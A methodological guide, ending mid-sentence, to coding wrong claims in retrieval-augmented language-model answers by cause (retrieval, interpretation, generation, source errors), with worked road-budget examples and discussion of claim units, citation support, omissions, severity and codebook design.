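# Coding errors in language-model outputs by hand: assigning wrong claims to causes, and how reliable the results are

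## How a language-model pipeline produces a wrong claim

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds documents and a language model writes an answer to a question from them. The steps from the stored documents to the finished answer form a pipeline. Organisations run pipelines over documents such as insurance policies, medical papers and lecture notes because the search step can supply material that was not in the model's training data or has changed since training.

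One way to study a language-model pipeline's mistakes is to have people read its answers and the records of how it produced them, then label each wrong claim. Social scientists call this labelling "coding", and it involves no programming. A claim is one statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself. A cause code names what produced the error, while a symptom code names only what is wrong with the text, such as a wrong number or a missing date. To assign causes, a coder has to know what the parts of a pipeline do and how each can fail.

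### The parts of a pipeline

Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question, in a stage that *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) calls the index process. Software cuts each document into passages, called chunks. An embedding model, a separate neural network, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages about similar things get similar numbers. A database stores the passages with their numbers.

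Cutting source text into pieces can destroy an answer. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cut the source paragraphs of a standard question set into pieces of 80 to 140 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and discarded leftover pieces of 20 tokens or fewer. With 80-token pieces, 23 of 500 questions lost their answer before any search took place. With 140-token pieces, three did. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe a case from their own pipeline. The text was cut just after a sentence stating that a travel company had introduced an online booking platform in April 2019, so the passage that the search found began with "The launch of this user-friendly platform". When asked which platform the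 company had introduced, the pipeline replied that the text did not specify one.

The second stage starts when a question comes in. The embedding model turns the question into numbers too, and the database returns the handful of passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Some pipelines first rewrite the question, for example by adding the subject from earlier in the conversation to "explain this further". Many add a reranker, a model that compares each passage with the question to improve the order of the list. The top passages join the question and the builders' instructions in the context, which is all the text the language model receives before it writes. Room in the context is limited, so a pipeline can find the right passage and still leave it out.

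The model then writes using the context, but it also draws on model memory, whether or not the builders want it to. Model memory, which researchers often call parametric knowledge, is what the model learned in training and can state without any passage.

Newer pipelines search and read several times, improving the query each round. This makes it harder to tell where an error began. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, point out that a bad search in the first round may show only as a wrong answer in the third, and that a later search may also correct the error. To follow an error through the rounds, a coder needs the trace, the full record of queries, passages, intermediate text and answer.

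### Three wrong answers about a road budget

Suppose a user asks a pipeline for a town's 2024 road budget. In the town's 2024 record, the council approved 4.2 million and later revised the sum to 3.8 million, so the right answer is 3.8 million. The database also holds the record for 2023, when the budget was 3.5 million.

The pipeline might answer 3.5 million. The two records share nearly all their wording, and the search step ranked the older one higher, so the 2024 passage never reached the model. This is a retrieval error, a wrong claim that arises because the needed passage is missing from the context. The model correctly copied the figure it was given, but that figure was for the wrong year.

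Or the model might answer that the final budget was 4.2 million, when the 2024 passage in its context gives that figure as the approved budget and another as the final one. This is an interpretation error, a wrong claim that misreports a passage the model had, so better search would not have prevented it. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) examines such cases by mapping how information moves inside the model. It finds that in failures the model combines the evidence less deeply than in correct answers, with less guidance from the question, and the context dominates the processing.

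A third possible answer is 4.6 million, which appears in no passage. This is a generation error, a wrong claim with no basis in the context. The model may have made the figure up or reproduced it from its training data, perhaps from another town's budget.

All three happen in real pipelines. Leung and colleagues tested theirs on questions about finance, law and medicine. One question asked about the financing of two companies, but the top-ranked passages all concerned only one of them. Another asked what sentences two defendants had received. The model had the passages but mixed up the two cases. It gave one man's sentence correctly, but for the other it gave his right to appeal instead of his five years in prison. A third question asked for a patient's medical history, and the model included Parkinson's disease, which was not mentioned in the context.

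Terms vary between studies. Leung and colleagues group errors by the pipeline stage responsible, so they count both the muddled sentences and the invented disease as generation failures, since the same model produced both. Separating interpretation from generation takes more work, because the coder must find the passage that the model distorted or establish that there is none.

Lists of pipeline errors tend to leave out a fourth possibility, that the source itself is wrong. Suppose the town clerk typed 3.3 million in the record when the council had voted 3.8 million. The search step finds the right passage and the model reports it accurately, but the user still gets a wrong figure. Leung and colleagues reasonably exclude faults in the documents from their scheme, because they want to know which part of a pipeline to fix. Translation research has long had a category for such faults. *The Devil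 is in the Errors* (2023) reproduces guidelines that tell annotators to mark a "source error" separately from errors in the translation. A codebook (the written list of categories that coders work from) needs a similar category, because without one coders must either blame the pipeline for the clerk's mistake or leave the claim without a code.

### Why an accuracy score hides the cause

Evaluators usually grade a pipeline by asking it a set of questions and counting the answers that match a reference answer. Under this method, 3.5, 4.2 and 4.6 million all count equally as wrong. A pipeline with poor search and a careful model can therefore get the same score as one with excellent search and a careless model.

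In Muthyam's experiment, the search step improved while the answers got worse. When the search returned five passages instead of two, it found the correct source paragraph for 83 per cent of questions, up from 73. The share of exactly right answers peaked slightly at three passages, but fell overall from 46 per cent with two passages to 37 with five. Someone watching only the answer score would have concluded that the search had got worse. The model was small and old, and could take in only 512 tokens. The five-passage prompts averaged 470, so part of the fall may come from text that did not fit. Current models can take in far more text, so the size of the effect should not carry over to them, but their answer scores alone still cannot show whether the search has improved.

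Accuracy can also overstate how well a pipeline's search works. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted questions by whether the context held enough information to answer them. When it did not, the best models of the time were still right in 35 to 62 per cent of cases. Memory explains some of this, but the pattern remained when the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer with no passages. So a pipeline that never found the 2024 record might still answer 3.8 million and be marked correct, although its search had failed. They also found that larger models did well when the context was sufficient, but when it was not, they tended to give a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models often gave wrong answers even when the context was sufficient.

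The cause of a wrong claim matters because different causes need different repairs. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe an insurance assistant that tells an officer that damage from a burst water heater is covered when the policy excludes it. The exclusion clause may never have reached the model, because it was split when the document was cut into pieces, ranked too low in the search or withheld by an access filter. In that case, the people who maintain the documents and the search need to fix the problem. If the clause was in the context and the model contradicted it, whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions needs to fix it. Darapaneni and colleagues object to calling both failures "hallucination", the popular word for anything false that a language model writes, because using one word for both obscures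 which repair is needed.

In the road budget example, the builders could fix the retrieval error by, say, tagging each record with its year and searching only within 2024. That would not help when the model took the approved figure as final. That error might require an instruction to report the latest revision, or a better model. To catch the invented 4.6 million, the builders could check that every figure in an answer occurs in some passage, and have the model decline to answer when none contains it. This check would miss 3.5 and 4.2 million, since both figures occur in the town's records. If the clerk mistyped, somebody has to correct the record.

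Even "retrieval error" may be too broad a category for an engineer. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) separates queries that were wrong from the start, for instance because they named the wrong entity, from sound queries that failed to retrieve the evidence. The system then repairs only the faulty part.

Leung and colleagues tested whether knowing the cause of a wrong answer is useful. Their pipeline gave 832 wrong answers on the English part of the test set, and an automatic classifier assigned each to a stage of the pipeline. They then changed how the software split the documents, passed more passages to the model, and ran everything again.

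| Stage held responsible | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting into passages | 239 | 88 |
| Search | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Writing the answer | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

The gain came entirely from the stages that the researchers had worked on. Errors in writing the answer rose slightly, possibly because some questions that used to fail at the search now reached the model and failed there. The counts for each stage are rough, since the classifier agreed with human coders about the stage in only 57.8 per cent of cases. But the large drop in the total does not depend on how the classifier sorted the errors.

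Of the first 832 answers, the classifier labelled 34 as fabricated and 178 as misinterpretations of retrieved text. Even if it mislabelled many of them, fabrication was probably not this pipeline's main problem, though it gets most of the public attention.

### Where the method comes from

Coding texts by hand is much older than language models. Content analysis, the social-science method of sorting texts into categories and counting them, developed alongside the mass newspaper, when researchers measured how many columns a paper gave to each subject. In 1952 Bernard Berelson defined it as the "objective, systematic and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication", where manifest content is what any reader can see on the page. This tradition produced the codebook, the practice of having two or more people code the same items separately, and the statistics, such as kappa,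 that measure how much they agree.

Assigning a cause to an error goes beyond Berelson's definition, because the cause is not visible in the text. The answer 4.2 million would read exactly the same if the software had cut the record between the approval and the revision and the search had returned only the first half. The model would then have reported its passage accurately, and the error would be in retrieval. Content analysts also infer how a text came to be, but they know these inferences are harder to defend than descriptions of what it contains.

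The practice of tracing errors to a component comes from language technology. In *Performance Issues and Error Analysis in an Open-Domain Question Answering System* (2003), Moldovan, Paşca and colleagues analysed a system of ten modules that answered questions from about a million documents, many of them newspaper articles. They inspected its internal traces and attributed each error to the earliest module that prevented a right answer. The module that identified what kind of answer was needed caused 36.4 per cent of the errors. For example, it classified "In what area of the world was the Six Day War fought?" as asking for a quantity. Another 25.7 per cent arose because the system did not add related words to its search terms, so a query about the murder rate in Windsor, Ontario, missed an article that referred to homicides. The retrieval module itself caused 1.6 per cent, although someone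 who saw only the irrelevant passages it returned would have blamed it rather than the faulty query it received.

Machine translation researchers began classifying errors by hand for much the same reason. In *Error Analysis of Statistical Machine Translation Output*, Vilar, Xu and colleagues (2006) argued that the automatic scores then in use could not identify a system's main source of error. They sorted errors by hand and found, for example, that wrong verb tenses made up 15.1 per cent of the errors in one English-to-Spanish test, which gives a developer somewhere to start. Most of their categories are symptoms, such as missing words or wrong word order. They also warned that the classification was "by no means unambiguous", and that one error often causes another.

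Barnett and colleagues drew up an early list for pipelines built on language models. They worked from three systems: a tool for reviewing research papers, a tutor for university students, and a biomedical test in which they put 1,000 questions to a pipeline and used software to grade the answers. They then read 40 of the problem cases and everything the software had marked as inaccurate. The seven failure points that came out of this work follow the order of the pipeline:

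1. The documents do not contain the answer.
2. The right document ranks too low for the search to return it.
3. The search returns it, but it does not make it into the context.
4. The answer is in the context and the model fails to extract it.
5. The model ignores the requested format.
6. The answer is too general or too specific.
7. The answer leaves out information that was available.

The first four failure points show where something went wrong, while the last three mostly describe the finished text, so the list mixes causes with symptoms. It has no separate entry for a figure that appears in no source, and it mentions invented answers only under the first point, as something the system may produce when the documents don't contain the answer. Barnett and colleagues give no count for each failure point and no measure of agreement between readers, and they acknowledge that the people who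 checked the biomedical answers were not experts in the field. The list is best used as a set of things to look for. Leung and colleagues call it the closest precedent for their own list, but they argue that it rests on pipelines too simple to show everything that goes wrong before the model starts to write, and they expand it to sixteen types.

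## Deciding which claims are wrong

Coders must decide which claims are wrong before they can assign causes. Their decisions depend on how they divide the answer into claims and what they check each claim against.

### Answers, sentences and claims

Coders can judge a whole answer, a sentence or a single claim. Suppose a user asks the road-budget pipeline how much the town budgeted for 2024 and what the money paid for, and gets this reply:

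> In March 2024 the council approved a road budget of 4.2 million, which it later revised to 3.8 million. This was more than the 2023 budget of 3.5 million. The money paid for resurfacing Mill Street and repairing two bridges. Work began in June and finished in October.

A coder might split the reply into ten claims:

1. The council approved a 2024 road budget of 4.2 million.
2. The council approved that budget in March 2024.
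3. The council later revised the budget to 3.8 million.
4. The 2023 road budget was 3.5 million.
5. The revised 2024 budget was higher than the 2023 budget.
6. The 2024 budget paid for resurfacing Mill Street.
7. The 2024 budget paid for bridge repairs.
8. The repairs covered two bridges.
9. The 2024 road work began in June.
10. The 2024 road work finished in October.

Now suppose the council actually approved the budget in May, and the repairs covered three bridges. The other eight claims are true.

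| Unit | Items | Wrong items | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Claim | 10 | 2 | 20% |

The claim is the best unit for assigning causes, because two errors in one answer can arise differently. For example, a model may misread a date and invent the number of bridges in the same answer.

The claim rate still depends on how finely the coder splits the answer. Someone who counts the approval and its date as one claim, and the bridge repairs and their number as another, gets eight claims and an error rate of 25 per cent. *DecMetrics* (2025) makes the same point about software that splits answers. A codebook therefore needs a rule for splitting, and everyone who codes an answer should work from the same list of claims.

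Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) write in *TriQua* that a claim with only one piece of information often loses the context needed to judge it, while a broad statement is too coarse to assess precisely. For example, "The repairs covered two bridges" means little to a coder who does not know which repairs. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model checking multipart statements as single units tended to pass them when the evidence supported only part of them. Liu and colleagues keep the core of a claim together with its context, but label the parts. In "the council approved 4.2 million in March 2024", the date would be labelled a qualifier and the rest the core, so a checker could mark the date wrong without rejecting the rest.

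Many teams now have a language model split answers into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had split from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original answer, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and the model had missed three claims. That is a good result, but even a rare misstatement can hide an error. If the model silently corrects a wrong date of birth while splitting, as in an example from *DecMetrics*, the coder marks the claim true and the error goes uncounted. Coders should therefore keep the original answer beside the list of claims.

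### Why longer answers contain more errors

If each claim has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims has at least one error with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 18 per cent for ten claims and 42 per cent for 27, the average number in the 15 answers above. Real errors tend to cluster, since one bad passage can make several claims wrong, so the true figure is usually lower than the formula gives, but it still rises with length. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) point to this effect in *Hallucination-Free?*, where the legal research tool with the longest answers of the three tested also had the highest error rate.

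The choice of unit can also change how large an improvement looks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the new model's claims were 33 per cent less likely to be false than its predecessor's, but its full responses were only 18 per cent less likely to contain an error. Both figures can be true because a response can have fewer false claims and still contain an error. If the pipeline corrected the date in the road-budget answer but not the number of bridges, the claim error rate would halve, but the answer would still count as wrong.

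In OpenAI's earlier *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the error rate fell proportionally more when measured by response than by claim. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the share of incorrect claims fell by about two-thirds, from 12.7 to 4.5 per cent, while the share of responses with a major incorrect claim fell by more than three-quarters, from 22.0 to 4.8 per cent. The two measures differ in more than their unit, because the second leaves out minor errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) counts responses with any factual error, so its response rates are not directly comparable with the older ones.

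A reply such as "I don't know" gives no answer to judge, so it is not a wrong claim. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* separates such abstentions from accurate answers and errors. On one test, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent of questions and o4-mini on 1 per cent, so counting abstentions as errors would hide a large difference in behaviour. However, "the town's records do not give a 2024 budget" is a claim about the records, and coders should check it like any other.

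### Whether a claim is true and whether its source supports it

Many pipelines attach a source to each claim. A coder then has two things to judge: whether the claim is true, and whether the cited source supports it. The answers can come apart, as they do in these versions of the 2024 budget claim:

| | The cited source supports the claim | The cited source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
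| **The claim is true** | "The final budget was 3.8 million", citing the 2024 record | "The final budget was 3.8 million", citing the 2023 record |
| **The claim is false** | "The final budget was 3.3 million", citing a 2024 record in which the clerk mistyped the figure | "The final budget was 4.6 million", citing the 2024 record, which says 3.8 million |

The true claim with the wrong source is easy to miss, because a coder who knows the right figure has no reason to open the link. But the citation is also a claim that the source supports the figure, and here that claim is false. The model may have found 3.8 million in another passage and attached the wrong link, or it may have relied on model memory, which could fail on the next question. The user cannot tell which happened or confirm the figure from the source given.

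A cited page can also have a working link and a relevant title without supporting the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports written by 14 models. For 12 of them, more than 94 per cent of the links worked, and for each of the strongest models, over 80 per cent of the cited pages were on the right topic. But the share of claims that passed a check against the cited page ranged from 24 per cent for the worst model to 77 per cent for the best, Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models may do better, but a coder still has to read the page.

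The choice of unit also affects measured rates of support. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites one audit in which sources fully supported 51.5 per cent of cited statements, and another in which up to 90 per cent of medical responses lacked full support. These figures are not directly comparable, because a response lacks full support if any one of its statements does.

When a claim cites several sources, the coder should judge separately whether each source supports it. *DeepTRACE* (2025) does this with two grids of statements against sources. One grid marks which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the other marks which sources support it. In the paper's worked example, four of the answer's seven citations are right, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. There are ten pairs in which the source supports the statement, and the answer cites four of them, so its citation thoroughness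 is 4/10. If the answer had given only one citation, and that citation was correct, its accuracy would have been perfect but its thoroughness only 1/10.

Researchers often call a supported claim "grounded", but the word has two meanings. In computer science, a grounded answer is faithful to the passages the model received, even if those passages are irrelevant or wrong. Magesh and colleagues use the word in a legal sense, which requires the main factual statements to cite valid, relevant legal authority. If a lawyer asks about Ohio law, the search returns a Texas ruling, and the model summarises it faithfully, the answer is grounded in the first sense. Magesh and colleagues would call it "misgrounded", their term for a claim that misreads its source or cites one that does not apply. A misgrounded claim can still be true, as in their example of citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police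 questioning, to show that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. They call a claim with no citation "ungrounded" and treat it as incomplete, since it makes no false statement about a source.

The legal meaning suits a lawyer, who needs to know whether the answer is safe to rely on. It is less useful for finding causes, because it uses the same word for search failures and misreadings. Researchers who report a "groundedness" score should say which meaning they use.

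### Facts that the answer leaves out

Suppose the pipeline replies only that the council approved a road budget of 4.2 million. That is true, and the 2024 record supports it. But the reply leaves out the revision, so the user is misled about the budget. Splitting the reply into claims will not reveal the omission, because the missing fact is not among them.

Coders can catch omissions by listing the facts that a good answer must contain before they read any answer. For the road budget, the list might contain only the final figure of 3.8 million. Coders should also decide in advance whether a good answer must mention the earlier figure of 4.2 million, which is a matter of judgement. If they write the list after reading an answer, they may assume that the facts it includes are the ones that matter.

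Medical researchers have gone furthest in counting omissions as errors, since a missing test or warning can hurt a patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate possible actions for each case beforehand, and found that omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors in AI advice. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions separately from harm caused by what an answer recommends. Using a language model as the main grader, it also found that omissions caused more harm on average for all six models tested. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful content, so a check limited to the claims in its answers would have shown almost no harm.

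The list can also come from a form or a patient's chart. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, uses a fixed set of fields and records an omission whenever the chart has evidence for a field and the summary does not. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of ward-round records for poisoning patients, counts missing information only if it is clinically relevant. This avoids penalising a record for leaving out trivia, but physicians must decide what is relevant.

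Omissions need their own rate, the number of missing facts divided by the number of required facts. Adding them to the wrong claims would combine counts that have different denominators. A longer answer has more chances to include a wrong claim, but also more chances to mention a required fact. For this reason OpenAI adjusts its scores for length on HealthBench, a test that grades medical answers against lists of criteria. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each further 500 characters lowers it by 2.99 points out of 100.

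### How serious an error is

A misspelt street name and a budget that is wrong by a million each count as one error, so coders have to record severity to tell them apart.

Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), mainly at the UK Health Security Agency, describe in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* a pipeline they built to read research articles and fill in a form with details such as each study's design, setting and outcomes. They ran it on 24 articles about measures against COVID-19 and compared 173 form entries with those that human reviewers had made for an earlier review. Two reviewers judged each entry independently, then agreed on a verdict with a third person present to settle disagreements. Each entry received one code for the type of error and a separate verdict on whether it was acceptable.

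| Code | Entries | When reviewers accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 72 | Always |
| Minor error | 48 | If a human reviewer might reasonably make the same mistake |
| Major error | 37 | Never |
| Missing data | 8 | Not if the article had the data and a human could have extracted it |
| Not stated in the article | 6 | If the model inferred the right answer or correctly reported that the article gave none |
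| Hallucination | 2 | Never |

Only 42 per cent of the entries were accurate, but the reviewers accepted 68 per cent. One minor error gave the location of a Glasgow study as "a city in Scotland". Listing an outcome the study never measured was a major error. The gap between accurate and acceptable entries was widest for outcomes, where one of the 24 entries was accurate and 12 were acceptable.

The reviewers counted an entry as "acceptable" if it would be usable with the model as one reviewer and a human as the other. An error that a second reader would easily fix might be unacceptable if nobody checked the form, so the 68 per cent does not apply to a pipeline with no human reviewer.

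The codes also mix severity with type. "Major" and "minor" describe how bad an error is, while "missing data" and "hallucination" describe what kind it is, yet each entry could receive only one code. A reported outcome that the study never measured could arguably be coded as a major error or a hallucination, so the count of two hallucinations may be too low as a count of invented claims. Recording type and severity in separate columns would avoid this problem.

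Coders often disagree about which errors are severe, so that grade needs a strict rule. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only when all three physicians had rated it severe, and otherwise moved it down a grade.

### When the standard itself is wrong

These judgements all rely on a standard of truth, usually a reference answer that somebody wrote earlier. If the reference is wrong, coders will mark true claims as errors and may miss false ones. The form entries in the public-health study came from people, who can also make mistakes and who sometimes went beyond the articles. For example, a human reviewer might label a study "ecological" (one that compares groups rather than individuals) when the article never used the word. Simmons and colleagues created the code "not stated in the article" for such cases. The specialists who reviewed the medical cases for Wu and colleagues changed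 the recommendations or added missing details in 61 per cent of them before approving them. When an answer conflicts with its reference, the coder should check the original source before marking an error. The coder should do the same when a screening model flags an error, because such models also make mistakes, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* acknowledges.

A reference answer can also be right when someone writes it and become wrong later. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked up the current answers to questions in five widely used test sets whose answers change over time. By July 2025, between 24 and 64 per cent of the reference answers to these questions were out of date, depending on the test set. One set still gave China as the world's most populous country, so a model that answered "India" was marked wrong. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong despite giving a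 current answer on up to 24 per cent of the time-sensitive questions in a set. These figures are approximate because software found the current answers, and human checkers judged the software's answers right in about 90 per cent of sampled cases.

Old passages cause the same problem inside a pipeline. One of the five sets, BoolQ, supplies a passage with each question, and the models Jiang and colleagues tested tended more towards outdated answers when given the passage. Such an answer matches its source but is no longer true. Coders should therefore fix a date for judging truth, normally the day the pipeline produced the answer, and record it in the codebook. An answer that was correct in November does not become an error if the council revises the budget again in December.

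Some questions have no settled answer on any date. The town's road budget rose from 3.5 to 3.8 million, but whether the council "increased spending on roads" depends on whether you adjust for inflation. Legal questions often depend on points that courts have not decided. If coders have to mark such claims "true" or "false", the error rate depends on their opinions. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by giving no harm grade to actions that the experts rated in the middle of the scale. Coders of other texts can add a "disputed" code, but they should report how often they used it, because moving doubtful claims into it lowers the error rate.

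## Writing the list of error categories

Once coders know which claims are wrong, they need a list of causes to choose from. The codebook needs a rule for each category as well as a name, because two coders who understand a name differently will get different counts from the same errors. "Misread the source", for example, could cover a date copied from the wrong line, a bad sum, or a claim that shares only a topic with the passage.

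### Building categories from outputs

Before anyone names a category, coders read a batch of outputs and write a short free note on each error. Social scientists call this open coding. The tutorial *Team-Based Analysis of Large-Scale Qualitative Data*, from a group that polls young people by text message, has at least two people do this separately. They read about 100 answers to each question, usually 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Coders of a pipeline's errors should read the trace along with the answer and note what they saw there. Notes need to be as specific as "2024 record not in context, figure comes from 2023 record" to help with the next step, because a note like "wrong budget" fits almost any cause.

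The coders then group notes that describe the same thing, which is called axial coding. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method on a pipeline that answers questions about scientific papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the pipeline's answers. They and a language-model developer turned the comments into 49 codes. Over three two-hour meetings, the whole team reduced the codes to 20 error patterns in seven categories.

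The developer and the scientists shared only 20 of the 49 codes, while 14 came only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists. In an answer about how engineers had tested a microphone array before using it, the main early test was missing. The developer recorded missing information, while the scientist also recognised an error about the order of the tests. A team that codes causes needs someone who can read a trace and someone who knows the subject.

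Each category then needs a written entry. *The Impact of Cybervictimization on the Self-Management of Chronic Conditions*, an interview study, uses a standard format: a label, a short definition, a full definition, when to use the code, when not to use it, and an example. The "when not to use it" part matters most where two categories are similar, because it can direct the coder to the correct one. For instance, an entry for interpretation errors should include an instruction to choose "retrieval error" if the needed passage was missing from the context.

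The next step is to try the list on outputs that were not used to write its entries. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a study of Korean psychiatrists' written answers, the researchers used the trial to check whether the pieces of text they were coding were too broad or too narrow, whether neighbouring codes overlapped, and whether coders could handle very short answers consistently. They then rewrote labels, definitions and rules where needed.

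A list of error categories usually needs more than one trial. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the phone maker OPPO listed the failures of research agents, programs that search the web repeatedly and write long reports. Five language models wrote the first notes, which the team condensed to 51 concepts. Three experts then separately coded 24 records of agents at work, spent about five hours discussing their disagreements, and revised the categories. They did this twice more, with 54 records each time, and finished with 14 categories.

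The OPPO team then coded 36 records from two agents whose output had not been used to build the list, and found nothing that needed a new category. This is encouraging, but a fault that occurs in one record in twenty would still have about a 16 per cent chance of not appearing in any of the 36 (0.95³⁶), if the records are independent.

When trial coding no longer leads to changes in the codebook, the team should freeze it and give it a date and a version number. If coders adjust a definition partway through the main coding, early and late items follow different rules, and a change in the counts may only reflect the new wording. If a serious gap turns up, the team can issue a new version and recode everything affected. The trial outputs should stay out of the final sample, because the coders have already discussed them and would agree on them more often than on new ones.

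### Starting from an existing list

Using a published list of error categories can save much of the work of writing one if the new pipeline has the same parts as the pipeline the list was written for. A published list is also the better choice for a team that wants to compare its counts with published ones. That team must keep the definitions unchanged, but it can add its own codes and report them separately.

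A list also helps people notice errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested their list with ten more scientists, who each wrote twelve questions about their own papers. The scientists first commented freely on the answers, then went through them again with 34 questions drawn from the list. In the free comments, only one scientist noticed invented citation details, such as false author names or journal titles. With the list, eight did, according to the paper's table. Some of the increase may come from reading the answers a second time.

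But coders who rely on a list may miss what it leaves out. In their free comments, three of the ten scientists pointed out invented technical content. One had asked what a diffractive optic is, and the answer explained it by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, when it works by diffraction. The first version of the list had no code for this, so the 34 questions did not cover it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues later added one, along with codes for invented mathematics and for false statements about outside knowledge. A team that borrows a list should therefore take free notes on a first batch of outputs before reading the list.

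### Sixteen types in four stages

Leung and colleagues provide the most detailed starting list of error categories for a pipeline that searches documents. They built a pipeline to resemble those in industry and studied its mistakes on two sets of questions. DragonBall has 3,108 questions in English and 3,601 in Chinese, covering finance, law and medicine. CLAPnq has 4,946 questions that people naturally ask, with answers in Wikipedia.

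For DragonBall in English, the software cut documents into 128-token pieces that overlapped by 25 tokens. The search returned eight pieces, a reranker kept five, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, wrote the answer. CLAPnq was already cut into self-contained passages, and the automatic classifier found no cutting errors there. A team whose documents are already cut could drop the codes for cutting errors.

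The sixteen types follow the order of the pipeline. The last column of the table gives each type's nearest match among the three causes: retrieval, interpretation and generation errors.

| Stage | Type | What happens | Nearest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking (cutting) | Overchunking | The pieces are too small to make sense alone | Retrieval |
| | Underchunking | The pieces mix topics, which hides the right one or distracts the model | Any of the three |
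| | Context mismatch | A cut separates a statement from the words that explain it | Retrieval |
| Retrieval (search) | Missed retrieval | The search does not return the needed passage | Retrieval |
| | Low relevance | The passages relate only loosely to the question | Retrieval |
| | Semantic drift | The passages match the question's keywords but not its meaning | Retrieval |
| Reranking | Low recall | The reranker drops a needed passage | Retrieval |
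| | Low precision | The reranker promotes irrelevant passages, which confuse the model | Any of the three |
| Generation (writing) | Abstention failure | The model answers when it should decline | Interpretation or generation |
| | Fabricated content | The model adds something that no passage or outside evidence supports | Generation |
| | Parametric overreliance | The model uses its memory instead of the passages | Generation |
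| | Incomplete answer | The answer is right but lacks critical details | None (omission) |
| | Misinterpretation | The model misuses or misreports a passage | Interpretation |
| | Contextual misalignment | The answer is true but does not address the question | None (no false claim) |
| | Chronological inconsistency | The answer puts events in the wrong order or time | Interpretation or generation |
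| | Numerical error | The answer has a wrong quantity or calculation | Interpretation or generation |

Most of the types in the first three stages involve a missing passage. One question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. A passage in the documents explained that it faces the ocean where 60 per cent of the world's typhoons form, but referred to it only as "the country". A cut had separated this passage from the text that named the Philippines, and the search missed it. Leung and colleagues attribute the error to the cut, but a coder who saw only the search results might choose "missed retrieval". With a list of three causes, both would choose "retrieval error".

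Missed retrieval and semantic drift are also hard to tell apart. The example of semantic drift is a question about the sentences two defendants received. The search found passages about both cases but not the one that gave the second defendant's sentence. That also fits "missed retrieval", which Leung and colleagues say can happen when the passages address only part of a question.

The hardest types to place involve questions that the documents cannot answer. Four of the sixteen examples are of this kind, and they are spread across three stages:

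- Under underchunking, a question asked what system a cleaning company had for safeguarding assets and keeping its finances accurate. The model offered the company's plans for managing risk.
- Under low precision, a question asked where a retailer's shares trade. The model answered "The New York Stock Exchange" after reading irrelevant passages that mentioned New York.
- Under abstention failure, a question asked how much a company raised in December 2018. The passages did not mention fundraising, and the model replied that the company had raised nothing.
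- Under parametric overreliance, a question asked for a company's total liabilities. The model produced 85 million dollars by adding and subtracting several sums.

None of these cases is a retrieval error under the three-cause scheme, because the needed passages don't exist. The choice between the other two causes depends on whether the coder can point to a sentence that the model distorted. For the cleaning company, the coder can point to a sentence about managing risk, so the error is a misreading. For the retailer there is only a shared place name, so the stock exchange is a generation error. The liabilities are ambiguous. Leung and colleagues attribute the calculation to the model's own financial knowledge, but if the sums came from the passages, another coder could reasonably call it a misreading.

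Chronological inconsistency and numerical error are symptoms, although they appear in a list of causes. In one example, the model was asked which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more. It named the right company but gave the reduction as 50 million dollars instead of 30 million, because it had added two figures from the context. The cause is an interpretation error, and the wrong number is its symptom. If the model had invented the 50 million, the same symptom would have had a different cause.

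Coders choose an error type only within the stage they hold responsible, so they count a wrong figure caused by a failed search as a type of retrieval error, never as a numerical error. The classifier labelled 16 of the 832 wrong English answers as numerical errors, but many more may have contained a wrong number.

### Lists made for other purposes

Martin-Boyle and colleagues wanted to know what scientists notice when they judge an answer, and their seven categories reflect that: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis of several papers, formatting problems and system failures. The first six mostly describe the text. In one hallucination, the pipeline expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", and based its explanation on the mistake. An author can tell from the category what to correct, but not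 whether the right definition was in the context.

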